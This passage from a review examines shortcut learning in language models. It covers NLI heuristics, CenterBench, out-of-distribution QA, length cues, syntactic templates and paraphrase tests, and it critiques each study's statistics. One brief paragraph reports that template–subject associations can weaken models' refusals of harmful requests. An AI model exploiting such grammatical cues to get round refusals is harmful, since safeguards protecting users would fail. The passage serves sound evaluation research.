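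GPT-4 lost the most accuracy on the altered MultiNLI items. Its score fell to 54.3% with the added negation, 67.4% with the repeated phrases and 70.0% with the biblical style. Flaws in the test may explain some of this. The program could have changed a premise's meaning when it rewrote the style. Two of the six negative phrases, "nothing comes from nothing" and "history never change", are not obviously true, so a careful reader could call a hypothesis containing one of them neutral. But those two phrases would affect only a third of the entailed items, or about 11% of the whole set, and GPT-4's score fell by 31 points with the added negation.

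Yuan and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They conclude that this notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, citing a gain of 40.9 points for LLaMA2-Chat-13B on the constituent items where the heuristic fails. The table also gives results for the items where the heuristic works, and the average across the two sets. It includes LLaMA3-70B, which Yuan and colleagues tested separately and which newer models have also superseded.

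| Model and prompt | Heuristic works | Heuristic fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 96.7% | 80.0% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 96.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, plain | 95.9% | 0.8% | 48.4% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, chain of thought | 53.9% | 41.7% | 47.8% |
| LLaMA3-70B, plain | 83.9% | 11.1% | 47.5% |
| LLaMA3-70B, chain of thought | 48.5% | 71.6% | 60.1% |

With chain of thought, GPT-4 clearly improved overall, but its score on the subsequence items where the heuristic fails fell from 73.5% to 61.3%. LLaMA2-Chat-13B answered "entailment" less often, but lost as much on one half of the items as it gained on the other, so it stopped following the heuristic without getting better at the task.

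The shortcut can also appear in a model's written reasoning. Gemini-Pro was asked whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" implies that the professor recommended the bankers. It wrote that the hypothesis "simply restates the same idea" and answered "entailment".

Giving a model a few solved examples often lowered its score. With three examples from MultiNLI in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on the lexical overlap items where the heuristic fails dropped from 83.8% to 38.7%. With examples from the shortcut sets instead, it rose to 90.3%. On the other two heuristics, however, even examples from the shortcut sets did not raise the score above what the model achieved without examples.

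### CenterBench: the same grammar without the plausibility

McCoy and colleagues kept all their sentences plausible, so HANS cannot show whether a model relies on what usually happens in the world. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a reader who knows about dogs and cats can guess who chased whom without working out the grammar. This shortcut depends on which nouns and verbs usually go together, not on words shared between two sentences.

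Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, built a benchmark called CenterBench to measure it. Its sentences place one clause inside another, up to six deep. With two clauses, the example becomes "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". The nouns come first and the verbs follow in reverse order, so the last noun goes with the first verb:

noun₁ that noun₂ that noun₃ verb₃ verb₂ verb₁.

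GPT-4 wrote 30 plausible sentences for each depth, and Madhusudan and colleagues checked and corrected them. A program made the implausible sentences by giving each noun the typical action of the next noun, so the doctor patrols, the police officer cross-examines and the lawyer diagnoses. Each plausible sentence has an implausible counterpart with the same grammatical structure, but not the same words.

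The 360 sentences have 9,720 questions, six for each noun. The two easy questions ask what someone did and who did something to them. The medium ones ask how many people or things the sentence mentions and what "the entity that was chased" did. The hard ones ask what events led to an action or what its consequences were.

Madhusudan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which have all since been superseded, along with reasoning versions of them. The table gives the gap on the easy questions in percentage points. A positive number means the model did better on plausible sentences.

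| Depth | Claude | Claude, reasoning | Gemini | Gemini, reasoning | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | −1.1 | −8.3 | 4.3 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 23.4 | 0.6 | 13.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 4.5 | 27.5 | 3.7 | 19.5 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 32.9 | 16.3 | 25.8 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 32.9 | 6.4 | 30.1 | 15.8 | 27.7 | 21.9 |
| 6 | 37.9 | 2.7 | 21.9 | 10.1 | 25.5 | 20.7 |

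Without reasoning, the gap widened until a depth of about four and then mostly levelled off. At a depth of six, Claude still correctly answered 80.9% of the easy questions about plausible sentences, but only 43.0% of those about implausible ones. Apparently, it could no longer follow the grammar and chose actions that suited the noun instead.

Madhusudan and colleagues report a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude, but its average gap across all depths and types of question is about 8 points, because there is almost no gap on the medium and hard questions. At a depth of six, the gap averaged over the three models was about 9 points. On questions about consequences, the models did slightly better with implausible sentences (20.4% against 14.8%). Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations lead models to wrong answers on these questions.

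Plausibility may not explain the whole gap. The implausible sentences use unusual verbs such as "echolocated" and "lane-split past", and readers can struggle to tell where one verb ends and the next begins in a string like "orbited cycled around". The unusual verbs caused little trouble at a depth of one, but they could matter more in a long string. Madhusudan and colleagues also accept that they changed how often the words occur together as well as how plausible the events are, and argue that the two cannot be separated.

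Reasoning raised accuracy considerably and almost closed Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences on easy questions. It helped DeepSeek much less at the greatest depths. On medium questions, Claude showed a new gap with reasoning, scoring 84.1% on plausible sentences and 71.0% on implausible ones at a depth of six.

The models' written reasoning shows how some errors arose. Gemini was asked what a bicycle did in one of the sentences and chose "cycled around" because it made sense, although the grammar required "orbited". It gave no answer when asked who read a mailman his rights, while Claude and DeepSeek correctly named the teacher. Madhusudan and colleagues also describe models overthinking a simple count in "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case". The models answered four instead of the expected three because they included the case,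 which seems at least as much the fault of the question as of the models.

In a trial with 24 people, the gap did not grow steadily. But the trial used only one sentence of each kind at each depth, with 18 answers per sentence, which is too little data to tell whether it does in general.

### When a second dataset has the same shortcut

HANS and CenterBench each target a shortcut identified in advance. A more common check is to test the model on another dataset for the same task. This is also an out-of-distribution test, but it exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut works less well on the new data.

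Suppose a model answers questions about a passage by choosing the phrase closest to the question's words. If this method gives the right answer for a share *a*₁ of the first dataset and *a*₂ of the second, the model's score falls by *a*₁ − *a*₂ from the first dataset to the second. If people wrote both sets of questions in much the same way, the difference may be close to zero, and the model will seem to have passed the test.

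Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined this for ten models trained on SQuAD, a dataset where the answer to each question is a phrase in a passage. They measured reliance on five shortcuts:

- The answer is close to words from the question.
- The answer contains words from the question.
- The answer shares a rare keyword with the question.
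- The answer has a typical length.
- The answer is the first name or other entity of the right type, such as a person for a "who" question.

For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those it can solve and those it cannot, and calculated how much lower the model's accuracy was on the second group, relative to the first. They then ranked the models by average reliance and compared this ranking with the models' scores on five other datasets. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ,

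τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*),

where *C* is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Agreement was about 0.8 for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, 0.75 for NewsQA and 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation set, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. SQuAD's validation set would therefore have been a better guide than SearchQA or NaturalQuestions for choosing the model least reliant on these shortcuts. With ten models, the differences among the higher values mean little, but the two low values stand out.

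Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the datasets share shortcuts by training the same model, RoBERTa-Large, on each of them and measuring its reliance on the five shortcuts in SQuAD. When trained on SQuAD, the model lost 3.2% of its accuracy on average when a shortcut did not work. The loss was about the same after training on AdversarialQA, NewsQA or NaturalQuestions, but around 15% after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA. Models can evidently learn SQuAD's shortcuts from other datasets. TriviaQA was still among the best datasets for ranking models, so a dataset can help to detect shortcuts even if models trained on it learn them.

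The direct measure also has limits. It covers only five known shortcuts, and questions that a shortcut cannot solve may simply be harder. A test on NaturalQuestions could also reveal weaknesses unrelated to these five.

### Text length as a shortcut

Testing a model on a second dataset can reveal a problem that held-out data from the first does not. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained the language model XLM-RoBERTa to recognise fake news in Urdu. In the training set, Ax-to-Grind, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. The model scored an F1 of 0.929 on held-out Ax-to-Grind articles. On another set, Notri-Fact, where both kinds average 160 to 170 words, it labelled 99.7% of the articles as fake, although only half of them were. A model trained on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind still reached an F1 of 0.771.

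Haroon reports an F1 of 0.005 for the failed test and describes it as an average over both classes, but a model that almost always answers "fake" would average about 0.33 on such a set. The 0.005 matches the F1 for real articles alone. The collapse is just as clear from the 99.7%.

A rule that long articles are fake would explain this result well, but the evidence that the model learned such a rule is weaker. When Haroon cut every article in Ax-to-Grind to 50 words and retrained the model, F1 on held-out articles fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the model could do nearly as well without the full difference in length. Some difference remained because more than half of the articles were already shorter than 50 words. Testing the retrained model on Notri-Fact would have been more informative, but Haroon doesn't report this. Researchers can be more certain of the cause when they plant a shortcut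 in the training data themselves.

Length is less likely to explain the other failures Haroon reports. In ISOT, an English fake-news dataset, all the real articles come from the news agency Reuters. XLM-RoBERTa scored a perfect 1.000 on it, as did two simple classifiers based on word frequencies, but it did no better than guessing on another English dataset. Haroon attributes this mainly to the model learning to recognise Reuters.

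For sarcasm, Haroon used tweets and longer forum posts. A model trained on the forum posts scored 0.642 on the tweets, not far below the 0.688 of a model trained on tweets. Haroon reports that a model trained on tweets collapsed on the forum posts, but writes elsewhere in the paper that a technical error prevented this test from being completed, so it is unclear whether the collapse happened. Haroon suggests that the model had used length as a sign of sarcasm. The training data offered little basis for such a rule, because sarcastic and other tweets had almost the same average length.

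## Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

Grammar, like text length, can act as a shortcut without involving any particular word. If nearly all the questions about countries in a model's training data have the same grammatical structure, the model could learn to answer any question with that structure by naming a country, whatever the question means.

A syntactic template is a recurring sequence of parts of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both consist of an article, adjective, noun and preposition, followed by another article, adjective and noun. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) used a program to label every word in a text with its part of speech and list the most frequent sequences of four to eight labels.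 About 76% of the templates in text written by models also occurred in pretraining data, compared with 35% of those in text written by people. The model OLMo, whose developers publish its training data, had already learned its templates by its first saved version, after 4 billion tokens.

Reusing common sentence patterns is not a fault in itself. A template becomes a shortcut when a model uses it to decide what a question is about. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models do this. They call a template *t* spuriously predictive of a subject *d* (a "domain", such as geography or cuisine) when it is much more common in texts on that subject than in the data as a whole:

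P(*t* | *d*) ≫ P(*t*).

This definition includes many harmless associations, since people naturally use "where" to ask about places. An association becomes harmful when a model follows the template even though the words indicate a different subject.

### Five versions of one question

Shaib and colleagues write each prompt in five versions to separate grammar from meaning. Their main example is "Where is Paris located?", whose template is adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle.

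| Version | Question | Same template? | Same meaning? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | yes | yes | France |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | yes | yes | France |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | yes | no | none |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | yes | no | none |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | no | yes | France |

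The antonym version is a kind of lexical distractor, since it keeps three of the four words. The disfluent version keeps only the name and the grammar. A model that answers "France" to either may be following the template, or it may have learned that "France" goes with "Paris", whatever the question. To distinguish these explanations, Shaib and colleagues also test the same pair of names in a template from another subject. A model that has only memorised the pair should still answer "France", but a model that follows templates should answer incorrectly.

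### Training on one template per relation

In their first experiment, Shaib and colleagues created the association themselves. They took facts from a dataset based on Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to, and gave each type of fact its own template. The training set had 21,606 examples, covering 10,225 names and 17 types of fact. They trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples, in versions with and without earlier training to follow instructions.

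Shaib and colleagues used sentences that express only an association between two things, avoiding phrases like "is located in" because these would reveal the subject. The table shows the wording used for countries. This wording goes between the names of a place and its country, except in the paraphrase, where both names come at the end. The table also gives the 13B instruction-following model's average accuracy over all types of fact.

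| Version | Wording for countries | Trained template | Another subject's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.13 | 0.24 |
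| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy on the exact version (first row) fell at every model size when the template came from another subject, by an average of 0.51 across all six models. Larger models were more accurate on paraphrases of the trained template, scoring 0.53 at 1B, 0.75 at 7B and 0.84 at 13B. But the 13B model did worse than the 7B model on paraphrases of another subject's template (0.50 against 0.63).

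The paper's most striking example, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is not typical of these results. The three instruction-following models gave the expected answer to between 13% and 24% of the disfluent prompts in the trained template, although Zewe reports in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, an MIT News article about the study, that models often still answered correctly when the question was complete nonsense.

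The low disfluent scores also suggest that the models did not rely on the sequence of parts of speech alone. If they had, the disfluent version would have scored as high as the exact one, because both have the same sequence. The 13B model instead did far better on paraphrases, which change the grammar but keep the meaning. It may have used several cues, including short common words. In the wording for countries, the antonym version keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the exact version, and the disfluent version keeps only "to". The paraphrase keeps "fundamental association".

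Shaib and colleagues regard the high antonym scores as a sign that grammar can override meaning, but this is doubtful for some sentences. To "lack a superficial detachment" is, if anything, to be attached, so a careful reader could read the antonym sentence for countries as meaning much the same as the original. Their example for another template reverses the meaning more clearly, changing "typically pairs with" to "rarely connects to".

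The comparison between subjects has a further problem. Every sentence means only that two things are associated, so its meaning doesn't indicate which association the model should name. Catalonia, for example, is associated with Spain, with Barcelona and with being a region. During training, the template was the main clue to which one to give. When Shaib and colleagues put Catalonia into the template for what kind of thing something is, the model answered "province". They counted this as an error because they expected "Spain", but it was a sensible answer given the training data.

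The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat the form of a sentence as a sign of its subject, and that neither larger size nor earlier instruction training prevents this. It gives less evidence about whether a model would rely on form over meaning in ordinary data, where words such as "located" or "eat" also indicate the subject.

### A procedure for finished models

For models they had not trained themselves, Shaib and colleagues needed another way to decide which templates belong to which subject. They turned to FlanV2, a training set that puts examples from older datasets into a fixed list of instruction templates. One of those datasets is Sentiment140, in which the task is to label a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Another is E-SNLI, a version of the SNLI inference task. They ran the test in three steps:

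1. They took the instruction templates from FlanV2 and wrote synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase versions of each.
2. They combined every example with every template and recorded which exact versions the model answered correctly.
3. For each example, they called the templates that had produced a correct answer "in-domain" and the others "cross-domain". They then compared the model's accuracy on the other four versions between the two groups.

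For instance, if a model labels a tweet correctly with templates 1, 2 and 4 but not with 3 and 5, templates 1, 2 and 4 are in-domain for that tweet.

To summarise reliance on templates in one number, Shaib and colleagues define a quantity for each domain, which they call its risk:

*R*(*d*) = average of [*M*(*e* | *p*⁻) + *M*(*e* | *p*⁺)].

Here *M*(*e* | *p*) is the probability that the model gives the expected answer *e* to prompt *p*. The prompt *p*⁻ breaks the meaning (antonym or disfluent) and *p*⁺ keeps it (exact or synonym). A large difference in *R* between in-domain and cross-domain prompts suggests a shortcut, provided the model also does well on the *p*⁺ prompts.

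In an ideal case, a model that follows only templates has an *R* of 2 in-domain and 0 cross-domain. A model that has learned the task has an *R* of about 1 in both, because it gives the expected answer only when the prompt makes sense. But a model that has memorised its facts has an *R* of 2 in both, so the difference between its in-domain and cross-domain values is also zero. Shaib and colleagues therefore look at the versions separately and compare them with a set of profiles.

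| What the model has learned | Versions with high scores in-domain | Versions with high scores cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| The task | exact, synonym, paraphrase | exact, synonym, paraphrase |
| Facts by heart | all five | all five |
| Prompts by heart | exact only | not needed to identify this case |
| Word cues | exact, synonym | none |
| Template cues | exact, synonym, antonym, disfluent | none |

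Results don't always fit these profiles. The 13B model from the training experiment had a high antonym score and a low disfluent score, which matches neither word cues nor template cues. The profile for memorised facts is also ambiguous when a model can guess its task. On E-SNLI, Llama 4 Maverick scored almost the same in both groups (0.84 and 0.81 with synonyms). Shaib and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, but a model that was good at inference and recognised the task from the two sentences and the answer options would produce similar scores.

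### Results on Sentiment140

Shaib and colleagues tested four models, all since superseded. The table gives accuracy on Sentiment140, with the in-domain score before the arrow and the cross-domain score after it.

| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
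| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

With synonyms, accuracy fell by 0.33 or more in three of the four models (0.37 for OLMo-2-7B, 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.33 for GPT-4o). Shaib and colleagues conclude that even large, fully trained models rely on the association between template and subject. On E-SNLI with synonyms, the same three models were also 0.15 to 0.31 less accurate cross-domain.

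Some individual answers suggest that a model ignored part of the question. When asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful tweet, GPT-4o-mini answered that the attitude was positive. It may have ignored "not" because the rest of the question resembled a familiar one, or it may have treated the odd wording as a mistake.

Other scores fit none of the profiles. On in-domain E-SNLI prompts, GPT-4o was right 89% of the time when the instruction was nonsense but only 44% of the time when it contained synonyms. The two scores should be equal if the model relied on the template, or higher with synonyms if it relied on the meaning. The scoring method might be partly responsible, because it searched the model's reply for the correct label, so a long reply that mentioned that label without choosing it could count as correct.

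### How much of the drop comes from selection

In the training experiment, Shaib and colleagues knew which template belonged to which subject before testing. In the test of finished models, they counted a template as "in-domain" if the model had already answered correctly with it, and as "cross-domain" if the model had answered incorrectly. A model will usually do better on a reworded version of a prompt it got right than on a reworded version of one it got wrong, even if grammar doesn't affect its answers.

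An invented example illustrates how large this effect could be. Suppose half of all combinations of tweet and instruction are clear and half are confusing. A model answers the clear ones correctly 90% of the time and the confusing ones 30% of the time, whatever the wording, so grammar has no effect. Within each half, the model's success with one wording is independent of its success with another.

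The model then gets 60% of the exact prompts right, and three quarters of those are clear ones. Its accuracy on synonym versions of the prompts it got right is

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.75.

Of the prompts it got wrong, only one in eight is clear, so its accuracy on their synonym versions is

0.125 × 0.90 + 0.875 × 0.30 ≈ 0.38.

This imaginary model has no template shortcut, but its drop from 0.75 to 0.38 is similar to GPT-4o's drop from 0.69 to 0.36.

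Shaib and colleagues also removed examples that a model answered correctly with every template, because these have no cross-domain prompts to compare. This takes the easiest examples out of the in-domain group and may reduce the bias. They don't describe removing examples that the model got wrong with every template, which would all add to the cross-domain group.

The paraphrases offer a partial check because they don't have the original template's grammar. A shortcut based on that grammar should not make them easier in-domain than cross-domain, but selection should, because a difficult tweet remains difficult in any wording. For OLMo-2-7B on Sentiment140, accuracy fell by 0.35 with paraphrases, almost as much as the 0.37 with synonyms. Grammar therefore probably didn't cause most of this drop. The paraphrase drop was smaller than the synonym drop for GPT-4o-mini (0.21 against 0.56) and GPT-4o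 (0.18 against 0.33), and for OLMo-2-7B on E-SNLI (0.05 against 0.15). The template may have had an effect in those cases, though the synonym versions also keep more of the original words.

The comparison would be stronger if the researchers assigned templates to subjects before looking at the answers. For example, they could ask for a tweet's sentiment in the grammar that FlanV2 uses for summarising news, and compare this with an equally clear instruction in the usual grammar.

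The number of prompts also seems to have been small. If each score is a simple share of correct answers, GPT-4o's Sentiment140 scores require at least 16 in-domain and 14 cross-domain prompts. With groups of that size, its synonym scores would be 11 out of 16 and 5 out of 14, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The groups could be larger, but the paper gives no error bars for these results.

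Shaib and colleagues call their findings on GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. Of the four models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have been trained on it, and its paraphrase scores also point most clearly to selection. The evidence that templates can become shortcuts is therefore much stronger for models trained to have the association than for models in ordinary use.

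### Rewriting the problems a model got wrong

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, collected the mathematics problems that five small open models had got wrong in four standard datasets. For each one, they found a problem with similar grammar that the same model had solved, and had a language model rewrite the failed problem using the solved problem's sentence structure. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this raised Qwen-7B's accuracy from 84.5% to 88.9% and Gemma-7B's from 37.8% to 46.0%.

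These gains also have a selection problem. Williamson and colleagues retried only the problems that a model had failed, so its score could not fall. The model would probably have failed some of the problems it had solved if those had been rewritten too. The rewriting may also have made the problems easier in ways unrelated to familiar grammar. For example, one problem began with Luke spending time at the beach building sandcastles, while the new version began with a sandcastle with four levels. Rewriting the failed problems in equally short sentences with an unfamiliar structure would help separate these explanations.

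They also report that the GSM8K problems each model got wrong had more complex grammar on average than those it got right. But the complexity score they describe as independent of length includes a count of nouns, verbs and numbers, so longer problems score higher. Longer problems also often require more arithmetic steps.

### Tracing cues to the training data

Newer models also respond to incidental features of a prompt. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model evidently knew the sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user. The researchers attribute such failures to how developers assemble the data for the later stages of training. Each part of the data teaches one behavior, such as writing code or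 correcting false claims, and its prompts may share features that are irrelevant to when that behavior is appropriate.

To find such cases, Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF, which describes prompts by attributes, such as restricting the format of the answer. One language model writes new prompts with random combinations of attributes, another scores the replies for a given kind of failure, and the tool then favors the attributes that occurred in the worst cases. For each model and type of failure, they examined 75 prompts from the search. Of these prompts, 52% led Claude Haiku 4.5 to wrongly contradict the user, compared with 23% for GPT-5.1, 12% for Gemini 3 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures don't measure how often users would encounter the problem, because the search targeted prompts that cause it.

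Murray and colleagues then slightly reworded each of the top prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. The failures were only marginally less common than with the original prompts, so they did not depend on one exact wording. The cue could still be grammar, vocabulary, formatting or the topic. For commercial models, nobody outside the company can check the training data. For Tülu 3, whose training data is public, Murray and colleagues traced many failures to patterns in that data. This supports Shaib and colleagues' general explanation, although the patterns need not be syntactic templates.

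This evidence doesn't show how well reasoning models resist template cues. Shaib and colleagues did not test any reasoning models, though Zewe reports that they hope to. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same models on ethical decisions posed in differently framed sentences. According to the paper, the versions may also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

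Shaib and colleagues also found that associations between templates and subjects can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. They did not try to remove the associations, but Zewe mentions that they may study training data with more varied templates as one remedy. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this remedy in *Mood Matters*. They found that refusals in 16 models depend partly on grammatical form, and that more varied training data reduced the problem.

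## Benchmark questions asked again in other words

Most benchmarks include only one wording of each question, so a model's score may depend on that wording. A paraphrase test checks for this. The tester rewrites every question, makes sure that the meaning and the right answer haven't changed, gives the model both versions and compares the answers question by question. Unlike a test of grammatical templates, a paraphrase test doesn't require the tester to guess in advance which feature of the wording matters. But if the model scores lower on the rewritten questions, the test doesn't show why.

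### Counting the answers that change

In an invented example, a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly in the original wording and 760 after rewording. Its accuracy falls by 4 percentage points because 90 answers change from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right.

If the rewriting made no difference on average, a changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the changes depart from an even split. With *b* answers lost and *c* gained, the statistic is

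χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) ≈ 11.4.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value above 11.4 less than 0.1% of the time. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

The 140 changed answers, 14% of the total, are harder to interpret. Models often choose their words partly at random, so some answers change even when the question stays the same. The tester has to run the original wording a second time to find out how many. If 100 answers change in that run, 50 in each direction, most of the 14% is ordinary variation. If only five change, nearly all of the 14% comes from the rewording.

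### Two small models and school science

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) used about 300 questions from each of the easy and harder parts of ARC, a multiple-choice benchmark of school science. Two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrote the questions for each other, so neither answered questions in its own style. They were told to keep every detail, including numbers, units and names, and the answer options stayed the same.

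A program removed stray quotation marks, bullets and labels from each paraphrase. It then checked that some text remained, that the text differed from the original and that it was at least 60% as long. If a paraphrase still failed after up to three retries, the program used the original question.

| Model answering | Questions | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% |
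| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% |

Navarro Carranza reports that more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but gives neither the counts nor a significance test. A gap of 6 points is about 18 of the 300 answers. By McNemar's test, that is significant if no more than 84 answers switched between right and wrong, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

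Faulty paraphrases are a more likely cause of the gap. The program didn't check whether paraphrases kept the original meaning, and Navarro Carranza found by hand that some had added or lost information. Falling back on the original question shrinks the gap instead, because an unchanged question can't contribute to it.

### Varying the strength of the rewriting

*Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote one paraphrase of each question and a DeepSeek model wrote another. Of the 27 open models, which had up to 27 billion parameters, 22 did significantly worse on Haiku's paraphrases than on the original questions by McNemar's test, and 20 did significantly worse on DeepSeek's. The five OpenAI models were tested only on Haiku's paraphrases,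 and all did significantly worse.

Cohen-Inger and colleagues report small losses, averaging 2.15% and 1.87% of the original score for the open models. GPT-5-mini fell from 90.56% to 88.35%, a loss of 2.2 percentage points, or 2.44% of its original score. With 14,000 questions, even differences this small are statistically significant. Some rows of the results for open models are inconsistent. One lists Gemma-12B as slightly more accurate after rewriting, but also as having lost 320 correct answers.

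The study varied the strength of the rewriting through temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. It used a temperature of 0.5 for Haiku and 1.0 for DeepSeek, so the comparison can't separate the effect of temperature from that of the model. The paraphrases meant to be stronger were closer to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for the others.

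A second experiment avoided this problem by having one model rewrite GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. But the average similarity hardly changed (0.954, 0.947 and 0.942), and none of the six models tested became steadily less accurate as the temperature rose. The study therefore can't show whether stronger rewriting lowers accuracy more.

Cohen-Inger and colleagues also found that the more accurate open models tended to lose more accuracy when questions were paraphrased, and they suggest that high scores depend on the benchmark's phrasing. Faulty paraphrases could produce the same pattern. Suppose paraphrasing made 3% of the questions impossible to answer, so that every model guesses among four options on those questions. A model that normally scores 90% loses 0.03 × (0.90 − 0.25), or about 2 points. A model that normally scores 30% loses only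 0.15 points, because it was mostly guessing already.

The researchers used a language model to check that the two questions in every pair had the same meaning. People also reviewed about 20% of the MMLU paraphrases and corrected the 1–2% that the model had flagged. Even so, one of the six examples printed in the paper drops the word "reciprocal" from a mathematics problem, so the two versions state different equations.

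### Stable scores and unstable answers

An average score can stay the same while many individual answers change, if the changes cancel out. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. They used deterministic decoding, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words.

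A paraphrase was kept only if it shared less than 80% of its words with the original, a language model judged the two equivalent, and an inference model found that each entailed the other. People then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the meaning was the same in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The table gives four of their results. The majority result is the one a model reached most often across all wordings of a question.

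| Model and benchmark | Score, original wording | Average score, all wordings | Score, majority result | Questions where majority and original differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9% | 55.4% | 54.3% | 23.3% |

Qwen3-1.7B had the same score on TruthfulQA by either method, although the result differed for almost a quarter of the questions. Some of these differences were changes from a wrong answer to no answer, which Faghih and colleagues counted on the factual benchmarks along with changes between right and wrong. This matters most on SimpleQA, where the model answered only 1.1% of questions correctly but its result changed for 21.8%.

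GPT-4.1's average on GSM8K fell by 4.3 points, but its majority score was almost the same as its original score. A few faulty paraphrases may have lowered the average without changing most of the majority answers. This is consistent with the human check, in which people did not accept 2% to 8% of the pairs. However, occasional mistakes on good paraphrases would produce the same pattern of scores.

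In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects because they looked at the worst and best cases. They gave eight open models about 20 rewordings of each problem. The worst-case score counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version, while the best-case score requires just one correct version. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K in the original wording, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best.

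A wide range is almost inevitable with so many attempts. A model with a 95% chance of solving any version of a problem, regardless of wording, would solve all 21 versions only 34% of the time (0.95²¹) and would nearly always solve at least one.

A model that scores 90% on the original questions can lose up to 90 points when they are reworded, but gain at most 10. The measure itself therefore largely explains why strong models lose more correct answers than they gain. This weakens the claim by Thakur and colleagues that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because they base it on that imbalance.

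Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% of right answers wrong, while adding whitespace did so for 11.7%. Extra spaces don't change a problem's meaning, so the 11.7% is a rough baseline for how often changing the text at all makes a right answer wrong. The kinds of rewording that caused the most errors were largely the same across models.

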